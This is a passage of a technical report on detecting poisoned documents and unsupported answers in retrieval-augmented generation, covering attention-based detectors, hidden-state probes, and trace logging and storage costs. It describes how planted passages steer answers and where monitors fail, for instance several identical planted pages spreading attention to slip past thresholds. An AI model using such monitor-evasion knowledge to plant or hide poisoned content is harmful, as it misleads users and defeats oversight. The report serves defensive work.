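Ten answers improved detection on every set, but generating them takes far more computation than reading the attention from an answer the system has to write anyway. With one answer, D-SCAN had only a small lead over the chat model, and on F1, which combines precision and recall, the chat model did better on all three sets, with 0.85, 0.76 and 0.83 against D-SCAN's 0.80, 0.74 and 0.80. White-box access therefore offered little advantage over that chat model in this comparison. But larger chat models from the same family did much worse, so an operator couldn't count on another model to match it.

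D-SCAN also detected attacks that failed to change the answer, although it did better on those that succeeded. Detecting failed attacks is its main advantage over checking the output.

The paper attributes most of the detection to the way attention concentrates on particular documents. Its tests on 2WikiMultihopQA support this, since removing the document-level features lowered the ten-answer AUROC from 0.93 to 0.81, while removing the token-level features lowered it to 0.86. On HotpotQA the token-level features mattered more. Removing them lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.75, while removing the document-level features lowered it to 0.80. A monitor that stored only the five shares for each request would therefore lack some of the information the detector uses.

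An AUROC of 0.87 is also less impressive when poisoning is rare. Suppose the scores for clean and poisoned requests both follow normal distributions with the same spread. At a threshold that allows 1% false positives, the detector would catch about 24% of poisoned requests. If 100 of 100,000 requests were poisoned, it would raise about 24 true alarms and 999 false ones. The real distributions may differ, so an operator would have to measure the detection rate at the chosen threshold.

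### When clean attention is concentrated

Both detectors need attention to be spread across the retrieved documents when none of them is planted, and the test questions may have made this more likely. All three of Ren and colleagues' question sets require facts from several documents, but a planted document can give the false answer on its own. D-SCAN may therefore have learned partly to detect how many documents an answer needs.

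Customers ask the shop many questions that a single page answers, such as how many USB ports a certain monitor has. The generator should then attend mostly to that page, and the pattern would resemble poisoning. These invented shares show the problem:

| Retrieved set | Shares of attention | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop request with the false passage C | 0.70, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Clean, one page answers the question | 0.74, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06, 0.05 | 0.93 |
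| Clean, the answer needs two pages | 0.38, 0.36, 0.10, 0.09, 0.07 | 1.37 |
| Five planted pages with the same text | 0.20 each | 1.61 |

A threshold that flagged the laptop request would also flag the clean question about USB ports. It would miss the five planted pages, because attention is split equally among them.

Randl and colleagues found evidence of concentration in ordinary runs, where nobody had poisoned the documents. Their RAG-E framework measures influence by changing the set of documents in the prompt. They found that generators used documents in a nearly binary way. A few relevant documents had a strong influence, while the rest clustered around half of an equal share, or about 0.05 with ten documents.

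RAG-E measures influence, not attention, so it doesn't directly refute the premise. But the detectors assume that attention tracks influence. If that assumption holds, attention should often be concentrated in clean runs too. Otherwise, concentrated attention is weak evidence that one passage controlled the answer.

The premise is more plausible when many passages repeat the same answer. Choudhary and colleagues took most of their passages from Google searches, which tend to return several pages about the same fact. Even so, the filter removed a passage from 9% to 36% of clean requests, depending on the question set. They acknowledge that when very few clean passages contain the correct answer, those passages may attract high attention and the filter may remove them. This error would be especially likely for the shop if it had followed the usual advice to keep each policy on one official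 page.

A missing document could have the opposite effect. If all five passages are off topic, the generator may spread its attention evenly across them. An entropy near 1.61 would then look healthy even though retrieval had failed. The total attention to the passages might reveal the problem, but normalising the shares discards that total. The lookback ratio, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024 and Geissler and colleagues applied to retrieved passages, retains some of this information because it also counts attention to the text already generated.

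The tests also provide little evidence about accidental errors, because neither detector was tested on old or mistyped pages. PoisonedRAG uses a language model to write text that leads to a chosen answer to a particular question. An expired holiday offer may answer the customer's question just as directly, or it may mention the return period once in a long list of terms. These two kinds of page could attract very different amounts of attention.

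An operator can check the premise before relying on it, without simulating an attack. The shop could record the entropy of several hundred requests that an employee has confirmed to be clean, with questions answered by one page kept separate from those that need several. If 5% of the clean single-page requests fell below 0.80, an alarm set at that level would miss passage C and every other case with an entropy of 1.00.

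### Whether attention explains an answer

A high attention weight doesn't guarantee that a token influenced the answer. Each head computes its output as a weighted sum,

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ is its value vector, which contains the information that the head passes on. A token with a large weight and a very small value vector adds almost nothing to the sum. Information also moves between tokens from layer to layer. By the middle of the network, the vector for a full stop may represent much of the sentence before it, so attention to the full stop can amount to attention to the sentence.

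Researchers have disagreed for years about what follows from this. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* recounts the early evidence. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often differed from other measures of importance, such as gradients. They could also often change the weights without changing the output much. That same year, Serrano and Smith found that an attention weight helped predict the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predicted it better. Both results are evidence against treating an attention map as an explanation of a model's answer.

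Choudhary and colleagues make a weaker claim. They use attention as a proxy that takes little compute, and say explicitly that they aren't claiming it measures a passage's causal influence. A monitor can use attention this way if it predicts poisoning or influence well enough on the operator's own model. Researchers have started to test whether it does by comparing attention with the effect of removing text.

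The results depend heavily on how the weights are combined. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* tested a plain average over all heads and layers, which predicted the effect of removals poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Averaging mixes useful heads with useless ones. When the model answered a question about the shortest of three field goals in an American football game, for example, one head attended to the three distances in the text, while others attended to words unrelated to the answer.

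The paper's method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. It scores source $s_i$ as

$$w_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\,\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i),$$

where $\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention to the source from head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, the researchers removed random parts of the text 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, or 64,000 runs in all. An operator pays this cost once per model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one run of the model over the same text. AT2 matched methods that repeat many removals for every answer, and coefficients learned on a general set of instructions worked about as well as ones learned on the task itself.

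A plain average has a further problem when several passages push the same answer. The model computes the weight on token $j$ by comparing a query vector $q$, from the token it is writing, with each input token's key vector $h_j$ of length $d$:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{\beta_j}}{\sum_i e^{\beta_i}}, \qquad \beta_j = \frac{q \cdot h_j}{\sqrt d}$$

Tokens with identical keys get identical weights. Since the weights add up to 1, none of $m$ such tokens can receive more than $1/m$. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, prove a more general bound for keys that are only similar. With $\lambda$ as the largest eigenvalue of the keys' covariance matrix, a measure of how much the keys differ, the highest weight among the $m$ tokens is at most

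$$\frac{1}{1 + (m-1)\exp\!\big(-\lVert q \rVert \sqrt{2m\lambda/d}\,\big)}.$$

When the keys are identical, $\lambda$ is 0 and the bound is $1/m$. The researchers also confirmed in practice that the highest attention weight on any important token fell as they added planted documents to a prompt of fixed length.

Their method, AttnTrace, makes two changes to the plain average. It counts only the tokens in each text that receive the most attention, which are often full stops and other punctuation. It also draws random subsets of the retrieved texts and averages the scores across them, so that in many draws a planted text competes with fewer other texts for attention. On HotpotQA, 95% of the texts that AttnTrace identified were planted, compared with 80% for TracLLM, a method that repeatedly changes the prompt and measures the effect on the answer. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per answer,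 compared with more than 100 for TracLLM. AT2 also did worse than AttnTrace in these tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because attention was split among the planted texts and because the most useful heads may differ between tasks.

These figures measure how well each method finds planted text, which isn't quite the same as measuring influence. But they show that attention can outperform leave-one-out removal when several documents support the same false answer. In that case, leave-one-out gives each document a contribution of 0, while attention gives each one a share.

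Removing a passage is therefore an imperfect test of whether attention to it was meaningful. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested this on long documents with text and charts. For 41% to 56% of the items, hiding one region that contained the needed fact made that region seem unnecessary, although removing every instance of the fact changed the answer. If the shop's assistant had drawn the answer "30 days" from both passages A and B, removing A alone would not have changed the answer. An engineer who saw that result alongside high attention to A might wrongly conclude that the attention was misleading.

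Attention is less informative when an answer requires several steps. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) tested INTRA, a system that selects pieces of text using the generator's own attention. Removing a highly ranked piece generally reduced the likelihood of the correct answer more than removing a lower-ranked one, so the ranking was informative overall. The researchers then looked at questions that need two pieces. In the shop, a customer might ask for the price of the model that replaced a discontinued laptop, when one page names the new model and another gives its price.

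In the paper's test, removing the piece that contained the answer lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by an average of 6.05, dividing its probability by about 420. Removing the connecting piece lowered the log-probability by only 0.16, reducing the probability by about 15%. When INTRA had found both pieces, the one with the higher attention score was the more important one in 47.3% of cases, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Attention identified useful pieces but didn't show which of them the answer depended on most.

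Reasoning models add another intermediate step. Passage C might lead the model to write "the page says 90 days" in its reasoning, and the final answer might then draw mostly on that sentence. Attention from the answer to passage C would be low even though the passage caused the error. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* treats parts of the model's reasoning as sources alongside the documents. An engineer could then trace the answer to a sentence in the reasoning, and that sentence to a passage.

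*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar approach to reasoning about images. Its estimator takes the attention weights of each head as inputs and predicts the effect of removing a region of the image. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads provides 1,152 numbers per region. The researchers collect these only from examples that the model answered correctly. A monitor also has to work on wrong answers, so an operator who builds such an estimator should include them in its training data.

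### Attention as a shortlist

Attention is most useful to an engineer for deciding which passages to test first. In the laptop case, she would rank the five passages by their share of attention, remove passage C and run the generator again. If the answer changes to "30 days", she has confirmed the cause with one extra run, instead of up to five if she tested every passage, or up to 50 if the system had retrieved 50. If the answer stays at "90 days", she can remove all the passages containing that figure at once.

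Wang and colleagues use a similar ranking to find injected instructions in long prompts. They use attention to select the most influential texts and run an existing detector only on those, which improved detection. They suggest using an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B when the defender can't read the weights of the model that generated the answer. The shop could do the same if it bought its generator through a commercial API. It would rank the passages using the open model, then confirm the ranking by removing the suspected passage from the commercial model's prompt, which doesn't require access to that model's weights.

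## Probes of the model's hidden states

Attention weights measure how the generator divides its attention among the passages. Its hidden states contain the result of processing those passages. A monitor can read these states with a probe, a small classifier or distance measure that estimates something about the run, such as whether the answer departs from the documents. Using a probe requires white-box access but usually no extra run of the generator.

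The simplest probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in a token's hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability, using the same kind of curve as Platt scaling. To find the weights, the shop would run several hundred questions with good and bad documents, label each run, and fit the regression to the stored hidden states. The labels determine what the probe detects, so it could be a groundedness check if they record whether the documents support the answer, or a poisoning detector if they record whether someone planted a page. Neither probe could distinguish the shop's December answer from its February one, because the hidden states would be the same.

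### The distance between answer and documents

Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, use a distance instead of a classifier. They represent the answer by a vector $a$ and the retrieved text by a vector $d$, then compute the Mahalanobis distance between them:

$$D_M = \sqrt{(a-d)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-d)}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the vectors normally vary in each direction. Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, while the Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to differences in directions where the vectors normally vary little. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A difference of 5 in the first number would give a distance of 0.5, and the same difference in the second would give 5.

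To compute $a$, LatentAudit averages the hidden states of the answer's eight most distinctive tokens at a middle layer, such as layer 16 in Llama-3-8B. To compute $d$, it runs the retrieved text through a separate embedding model and converts the result to the right length with a linear map. The researchers describe the monitor as needing no training, although they fit this map on 200 labelled examples. In one test, the AUROC was 0.648 without the map and 0.942 with it.

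The main test used 2,000 answers from each of three question sets, half of them faithful to the retrieved text and half contradicting it. Across five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, LatentAudit's AUROC ranged from 0.905 on HotpotQA to 0.948 on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. With Llama-3-8B on PubMedQA, LatentAudit scored 0.942 and took 0.77 milliseconds per answer, while GPT-4o as a judge scored 0.948 and took about 5.3 seconds.

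LatentAudit's F1 in that test was 0.869. If its miss rate and false positive rate were equal, it would have caught about 87% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 13% of the good ones. At those rates, if 2% of the shop's answers departed from the documents, only about 12% of the alarms would be correct. The researchers chose the threshold that maximised the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The shop would need a stricter threshold because that method doesn't account for how rare bad answers are.

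A second test covered three kinds of failure. The table shows the AUROC for separating each kind from faithful answers, across four models.

| Question set | Documents contradict the answer | Documents from the wrong source | Documents only partly support the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 0.994–0.998 | 0.954–0.971 | 0.922–0.976 |
| HotpotQA | 0.986–0.993 | 0.965–0.976 | 0.821–0.855 |

The weakest results are for partly supported answers on HotpotQA, where the researchers removed one of the two documents needed for each answer. In the shop, the same gap could arise when a customer asks which of two laptops has the longer return period and the retriever finds only one of their pages. The answer is still on the same subject as that page, so the distance may stay small. One-word answers also caused errors on HotpotQA, which is a concern because the shop's monitor has to check short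 answers such as "90 days".

The contradictions in the second test appear easier to detect than those in the first. With Llama-3-8B on PubMedQA, the AUROC for contradictions was 0.998 in the second test and 0.942 in the first. The paper also describes its contradictions in two ways, as replaced documents and as names swapped in the answer. The results may therefore depend heavily on how the researchers built the bad cases.

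Yu, Xing and Han acknowledge that LatentAudit checks whether an answer follows from the retrieved evidence, not whether the evidence is true. Like other groundedness checks, it should therefore pass "90 days" when passage C is the only relevant passage. The researchers suggest first checking each document against a trusted signature, much as the shop could do with content hashes.

### Reliance on documents and on memory

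A generator can receive good documents and still answer from its training. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) try to detect this by scoring the generator's use of the documents and its use of its training separately. One score corresponds to the attention heads in each layer, which move information between tokens, including from the documents to the answer. The other corresponds to the layer's feed-forward network, which then adds to the hidden state. Research suggests that these networks store much of what the model learned in training.

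The first score, the external context score $E$, measures how closely the token being written matches the retrieved text. For each attention head, ReDeEP selects the 10% of retrieved tokens with the highest attention weights and averages their top-layer hidden states. $E$ is the cosine similarity between this average and the top-layer hidden state for the token being written.

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction. ReDeEP converts the hidden states before and after the network into next-token probabilities, $q_{\text{before}}$ and $q_{\text{after}}$, and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is 0 when they are identical:

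$$P = \text{JSD}(q_{\text{before}} \,\|\, q_{\text{after}})$$

A network that moved most of the probability from "30" to "14" would get a high score. ReDeEP adds up the scores from selected layers and heads to get a warning score for each token, then averages over the answer:

$$\text{warning} = \alpha \sum_{\text{layers}} P - \beta \sum_{\text{heads}} E$$

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher external context scores on supported answers than on unsupported ones. ReDeEP's detection AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.84, depending on the model, dataset and version of the method. Sun and colleagues restrict their work to accurate and relevant documents. If the prompt contained the false passage C, the warning score would fall when the model relied heavily on the documents and rise when it ignored passage C and correctly answered from memory.

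Later methods keep the basic idea but change the measurements. In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) measure reliance on documents by replacing the retrieved passages with random ones and comparing the next-token probabilities. If passages about kettles replaced the shop's passages about returns, the probability of "90" should fall sharply, because the answer came from the documents. They measure reliance on memory by how late in the layers the model's next-token prediction settles. They report an AUROC above 0.9 on HalluRAG, a set of RAG answers. They also tested whether the scores behaved as expected and found, for example, that the memory score was higher when the model had no documents. LUMINA's main definitions assume that the documents are correct and sufficient, so, like ReDeEP, it can miss errors when they are not.

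*SEReDeEP* (2025) adds semantic entropy to ReDeEP, and *InterpDetect* (2025) builds a detector on ReDeEP's two scores. *FACTUM* (2026) looks for false citations. It argues that instructions and the user's question dilute ReDeEP's context score, but the formula in the ReDeEP paper counts only retrieved tokens.

*RAGognizer* (2026) trains a detector as part of the generator. Its AUROC was 0.938 when the supplied text contradicted the model's memory and 0.693 when there was no text. The researchers trained the detector to flag departures from the supplied text, so the first figure is not evidence that it can detect false documents.

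### A shortcut in the test data

Much of the evidence for ReDeEP comes from RAGTruth, the collection in which people marked unsupported words. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, noticed that it mixes three tasks with very different error rates. They tested ReDeEP and a linear probe on each task with Llama-2-7B:

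| Task | Answers with unsupported content | ReDeEP, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from structured data | 86% | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Summarising news | 46% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| All three together | – | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Both detectors did better on the mixture of tasks than on any single task. A detector can achieve this by giving higher scores to answers written from structured data, because most of those answers contain errors. The researchers built a classifier that flagged all of those answers and no others. Its AUROC was 0.712, close to ReDeEP's 0.733, although it did not use the text of the answers.

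A probe trained on the shop's traffic could learn a similar shortcut. If most of its bad examples concerned laptops, it might just learn to recognise questions about laptops. The shop should compare the probe with a rule that uses only the product category, and measure the probe's AUROC within each category.

### Hidden states under poisoning

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, train a probe to detect poisoning directly. RevPRAG takes the last token of the prompt, just before the generator starts its answer, and collects that token's hidden states from every layer. A neural network converts them into a shorter vector. During training, the network receives a run $x_a$, another run $x_p$ with the same label, and a run $x_n$ with the other label. It minimises

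$$L = \max\big(\text{dist}(x_a, x_p) - \text{dist}(x_a, x_n) + m,\; 0\big),$$

where the distances are between the shorter vectors. This brings runs with the same label together and separates the others by at least the margin $m$. To classify a new run, RevPRAG finds the nearest of 100 labelled examples and assigns the same label.

Across five models and three question sets, it detected 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and raised false alarms on 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones. Results were similar with four retrievers, three attacks and one to five planted passages. If 100 of the shop's 100,000 requests were poisoned, even a 1% false positive rate would mean about ten false alarms for each poisoned request detected.

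These results compare runs in which the system retrieved accurate text and answered correctly with runs in which it retrieved planted text and gave the attacker's answer. The labels don't cover attacks that failed or non-malicious documents that led to a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues added spelling and grammar mistakes to clean passages, which had little effect on detection. But those edits preserved the meaning, so they don't test cases like an expired offer, which is well written but contains the wrong number.

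The probe may also have learned features of the attack texts, such as the copied questions that Kumar and Sahaym found in PoisonedRAG's passages, rather than general features of false information.

Ren and colleagues also tested RevPRAG and ReDeEP alongside their attention-based detector, with two of the five documents planted. The table gives the AUROC of both methods.

| Question set | RevPRAG | ReDeEP |
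|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| MuSiQue | 0.74 | 0.77 |

In the original paper, RevPRAG detected 97.3% of poisoned answers on HotpotQA with Llama3-8B, at a false positive rate of 1.7%. Those rates alone correspond to an AUROC of about 0.98, far above the 0.71 in the rerun. The number of planted passages probably doesn't explain the gap, since RevPRAG also did well with two in the original tests. But the rerun used a different retriever and model version, and it included attacks that hadn't changed the answer. Researchers may also tune a competing method less carefully than their own. Until she has tested the probe on her own system, an operator can reasonably expect an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.98.

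ReDeEP did better than RevPRAG here, although it was designed for a different failure. This may be because planted text makes the model rely unusually heavily on the documents. If so, a low warning score would indicate poisoning, the reverse of how ReDeEP normally works.

### Information too weak for an alarm

A probe can find real information in a model's hidden states and still be useless as a monitor. Yu and colleagues found that models often mention a conflict between sources but still give dangerous advice. They also tested whether hidden states predict that advice. They recorded Qwen2.5-7B's states in the third turn of each conversation, when the user asked about the conflict. For each of the model's 28 layers, they trained a logistic regression to predict whether the recommendation in the fourth turn would be dangerous.

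With 100 dangerous and 100 safe cases, the best probe was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, the best probe was right 57.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that the larger model represents information about the danger but fails to use it in its recommendations.

That conclusion is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. The probe was most accurate at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing, and its accuracy declined in later layers. The conversations followed only six scripts, so the probe may have partly learned to tell the scripts apart. The labels also came from the judge model that agreed poorly with people.

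Even if the probe detects danger itself, it would make a poor alarm. If it caught 64.5% of dangerous cases and wrongly flagged 35.5% of safe ones, and 2% of conversations led to dangerous advice, it would raise about 27 false alarms for every true one. The result is useful mainly to researchers studying where the model goes wrong.

### New models, retrievers and attacks

A probe fitted to one model generally doesn't work on another. The 1,500th number in a Llama hidden state has no fixed relation to the 1,500th number in a Qwen hidden state, and the vectors may have different lengths. Further training of the same model can also change its hidden states enough to affect the probe. The shop would therefore have to keep its labelled questions and, after each model update, rerun them, then refit and retest the probe.

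LatentAudit may not need many calibration examples. Its AUROC on PubMedQA was 0.912 with 50 examples, 0.942 with 200 and 0.943 with 1,000. It also needs a suitable layer for each model, which the researchers choose using the same examples. Yeh and colleagues criticise ReDeEP for needing a new selection of heads and layers for each dataset as well as each model.

Results on new kinds of questions are less encouraging. Dubanowska and colleagues tuned ReDeEP on RAGTruth and tested it on Dolly, another set of answers with source documents. Its AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.62 when they tuned it on Dolly. They also trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The overall AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.55.

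LatentAudit transferred better between datasets. Its AUROC on HotpotQA fell from 0.928 to 0.916 when it used the covariance and threshold from PubMedQA, and its AUROC on PubMedQA fell from 0.942 to 0.902 when it used those from HotpotQA. Comparing the answer with the documents may transfer better than searching the hidden states for a general sign of error. But these AUROCs can't show whether the old threshold still gave an acceptable false positive rate.

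The artificial contradictions may also have made the task easier. SAPLMA, an older probe that classifies statements as true or false, reached an AUROC of 0.878 in LatentAudit's PubMedQA test with Llama 2, but only 0.570 when Dubanowska and colleagues tested it on RAGTruth's question-answering task with the same model family. The datasets differ in other ways, but the gap is a reason to test probes on errors that a generator made by itself.

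A new retriever affects a probe indirectly, by changing the passages in the prompt. RevPRAG worked with all four retrievers in its original tests, so a new retriever may be a smaller problem than a new generator. New attacks are harder to prepare for, because an attacker can keep rewriting a page until it gets past the probe. Tan and colleagues suggest retraining the probe on examples of new attacks, but this helps only after someone has noticed the attack. The shop could estimate its exposure by training the probe on two kinds of attack and testing it on a third, then repeating the test with expired and mistyped pages.

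Yu, Xing and Han suggest that an operator without access to the generator's hidden states could apply LatentAudit to a smaller open model. The same caution applies as when using a stand-in model's attention weights. The researchers haven't tested LatentAudit on models with 70 billion or more parameters, so its results on small models are weak evidence of how well it would work on the largest ones.

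### An alarm without a document

If LatentAudit flags an answer because its distance is 5.9 and the threshold is 5.4, the reviewer learns that the answer may depart from the documents, but not which claim is wrong or which document would correct it. RevPRAG returns "poisoned" or "correct", and its nearest labelled example is another run, so it doesn't identify a suspicious passage in this one. The chunk-level version of ReDeEP helps a little more, since it pairs each part of the answer with the piece of context that received the most attention.

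With only the alarm, the shop's reviewer could block the answer or look up the return policy herself. To find the cause, she needs the passages from the logged prompt so that she can test the effect of removing each one. She could also recompute the probe's score each time. If removing passage C changed RevPRAG's label from "poisoned" to "correct", she would have a reason to examine that page first, though she would still have to check its figure against the shop's policy.

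## What to log, and what it costs

An engineer can test the effect of removing passage C only if she still has the prompt that contained it. If someone has edited the shop's pages since the customer asked, rerunning the question may retrieve different text and produce the right answer, leaving her unable to reproduce the error. Production logs must therefore cover intermediate steps such as retrieval, as well as inputs and outputs, according to *Introduction to evaluation & monitoring RAG applications*, a guide from the data software company Databricks. The shop doesn't have to log every signal, though, because an engineer can compute many of them later from a small saved record.

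### What to capture and what to recompute

Some data exists only while the system handles the request, or changes soon afterwards. The shop should save:

- the question, the search query that the system made from it, and the time
- the index version, the embedding model and any reranker
- the passages that the retriever returned, with their versions, order and scores
- the final prompt
- the generator's exact version and settings
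- the answer, its citations, and any confidence score or token probabilities

An engineer can later use this record to compute each passage's contribution, check whether the passages support the answer, and calculate the gap and spread of the retrieval scores. If the team runs its own generator and still has the model's files, the engineer can also recover attention weights and hidden states by running the model over the saved prompt and answer.

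BM25 scores depend on the whole index, so the shop would need a copy of February's index to recompute passage C's February score. Saving the five retrieval scores takes far less space than keeping that copy.

Recomputing contributions requires the same generator, but a general model name can refer to different versions over time. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), an article from the database company Greptime, gives the example of a request for "gpt-4o" that returns an answer from "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". The trace should include the exact version name. Commercial suppliers also withdraw old versions, and a leave-one-out test run after that would measure how a different model behaves, so the shop shouldn't wait months to test important cases.

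The same model may also word its answer differently the second time. An engineer who runs her own model can avoid this by rescoring the saved answer, as Randl and colleagues do. With most commercial interfaces, she has to generate new answers.

The shop can archive the text of each passage version once and put only content hashes in its traces. A hash takes less space than the text, but it can't restore a passage that someone has deleted. If 5,000 requests retrieve the same version of passage C, the archive still holds one copy. When a system only joins the instructions, passages and question, an engineer can rebuild the final prompt and check it against a saved hash. If a summariser has changed the passages, the shop should save the whole prompt.

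### A trace for the laptop question

This invented trace of the February request assumes that passage C is the expired holiday offer.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Request and time | 48213, 12 February, 14:06 |
| Question | "How long do I have to return a laptop?" |
| Search query | Same as the question |
| Index and embedding model | Index 311, embedding model 4 |
| Reranking and pruning | None |
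| Prompt | Template 12, passages in ranked order, hash 5e07… |
| Generator | Version 7.2, temperature 0 |
| Answer and citation | "90 days", citing C |
| Confidence | 0.97; the token "90" had a probability of 0.96 |
| Checks | Answer supported by C; passages give different periods (90 and 30) |
| Chance of selection for detailed checks | 1% |

A second part lists the passages:

| Rank | Passage | Score | Source | Last edited | Hash |
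|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, version 1 | 0.86 | Promotions page | November | 9c41… |
| 2 | A, version 6 | 0.84 | Returns policy | June | 27af… |
| 3 | B, version 2 | 0.81 | Laptop buying guide | August | e0b8… |
| 4 | D, version 3 | 0.62 | Laptop cleaning tips | March | 51d3… |
| 5 | E, version 1 | 0.58 | Opening hours | January | 7a96… |

An employee who knows the returns policy could spot the likely cause from these two tables.

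An engineer could also search the log for other requests that retrieved the same text. Suppose 340 requests since the offer ended included the hash 9c41…, and 290 of them produced the answer "90 days". The shop could correct the page and write to those 290 customers before they missed the deadline. The search works only if the shop logs every request.

### What standard tracing software records

Many companies record their programs' activity with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes tracing software and standards. Its traces consist of spans, each describing one operation, such as a search or a model call. The project's conventions for generative AI define common field names, so software from different companies can read the same trace.

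OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* include a span for retrieval, with fields for the data source, the number of results requested, the search query, and each document's identifier and score. The query and the documents are optional fields that the operator has to turn on, as are the prompt and the answer. With the default settings, the laptop trace would contain the model's name, the token counts, the timing and the reason the generator stopped writing. These would all look normal, and the trace would not include "90 days" or passage C.

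Even with the optional fields turned on, the retrieval span has no standard field for the index version, the content hash, or the people who can edit the source, so the shop would have to add its own. Greptime describes a separate event for evaluation results, which could store the outcome of a groundedness check or the score behind an alarm. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that OpenTelemetry only transports such scores, so the operator needs other software to compute them.

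The conventions may also change. Wang reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had published no official release there by August 21. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, found them still marked "Development" and advises developers to pin the version they use. Products don't always use the conventions' names. Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry* page describes its exported traces as following the conventions, but lists the supplier field as `gen_ai.model.provider` instead of `gen_ai.provider.name`. A search for one name would miss traces that use the other.

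Adding tracing to a RAG system takes staff time as well as storage. Engineers have to find where in the code to record data, match each operation to OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions, test the result and maintain it as the software changes. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), this takes substantial engineering time for each new framework. The project has tested whether AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

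### Storing attention and hidden states

Suppose a model with 32 layers of 32 heads reads 4,000 input tokens and writes 200. Each head in each layer produces one weight for every pair of output and input tokens. At two bytes per weight, the full set takes

$$32 \times 32 \times 200 \times 4{,}000 \times 2 \approx 1.64 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 1.6 GB for one answer. Most of the detail is unnecessary for monitoring, since the poisoning detectors reduce it to a few numbers. The table compares several ways to store the data, assuming ten retrieved documents and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-3-8B.

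| Data stored | Per answer | For 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every attention weight | 1.6 GB | 164 TB |
| One attention share per document for each head | 20 KB | 2 GB |
| One attention share per document | 20 bytes | 2 MB |
| Hidden states of all tokens in all layers | 1.1 GB | 110 TB |
| One averaged hidden state | 8 KB | 0.8 GB |
| Text of the prompt, at four bytes per token | 16 KB | 1.6 GB |

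Saving a share for each head takes little more storage than saving the prompt. Unlike saving a single share per document, it lets an engineer change how much each head counts without running the model again.

There is usually no full set of weights to save anyway. Fast attention code, of which FlashAttention is the best-known example, never holds all of them in memory. For one head and one output token, let $\beta_j$ be the raw score of input token $j$ and $v_j$ its value vector. The code reads the input tokens in blocks and keeps only the highest score so far, $m$, and two running totals:

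$$s = \sum_j e^{\beta_j - m}, \qquad u = \sum_j e^{\beta_j - m}\, v_j$$

When a new block raises the highest score from $m$ to $m'$, the code multiplies both totals by $e^{m-m'}$ and adds the new block's terms. After the last block, the head's output is $u/s$. The weight on token $j$ is $e^{\beta_j - m}/s$, which depends on the final $m$ and $s$, and the code has discarded the individual scores by the time it has those values. Discarding them makes the code fast, because moving a large table of weights in and out of the graphics processor's main memory would take longer than recomputing parts of it.

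Choudhary and colleagues say their attention scores need no extra run of the model. This is true if the generator uses slower code that returns the attention weights. An operator who wants to keep the fast code can instead run the model once more over the saved prompt and answer, with code that computes the attention weights one layer at a time. Each layer's weights for the 200 output tokens take about 51 MB, and the program can add them up for each document and discard them before starting the next layer.

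### What each signal costs

The table assumes ten retrieved documents and a 200-token answer. A "run" is one use of the generator or another language model. The last column refers to the four monitoring jobs: noticing a wrong answer, noticing corrupted retrieval, finding the document at fault, and explaining the failure.

| Signal | Extra runs | Storage | Access needed | Who can interpret it | Jobs |
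|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness and citation checks | 1 or more, by a judge model | Under 1 KB | Answer and passages | Support staff | Notice unsupported answers |
| Token probabilities | 0 | 400 bytes | Some commercial interfaces | Engineer | Notice some guesses |
| Agreement between ten answers | 9 | 8 KB | Any interface | Support staff | Notice some guesses |
| Retrieval scores | 0 | 40 bytes | Search software | Search engineer | Notice some missing documents and some planted ones |
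| Differences between figures in the passages | 0 | Under 1 KB | Passages | Support staff | Notice possible corruption; help explain it |
| Source, dates and hashes | 0 | 1–2 KB | Document store | Staff who know the policy | Notice corruption; narrow down the document; help explain it |
| Leave-one-out | 10 | 40 bytes | Any interface | Engineer | Find the document; help explain the failure |
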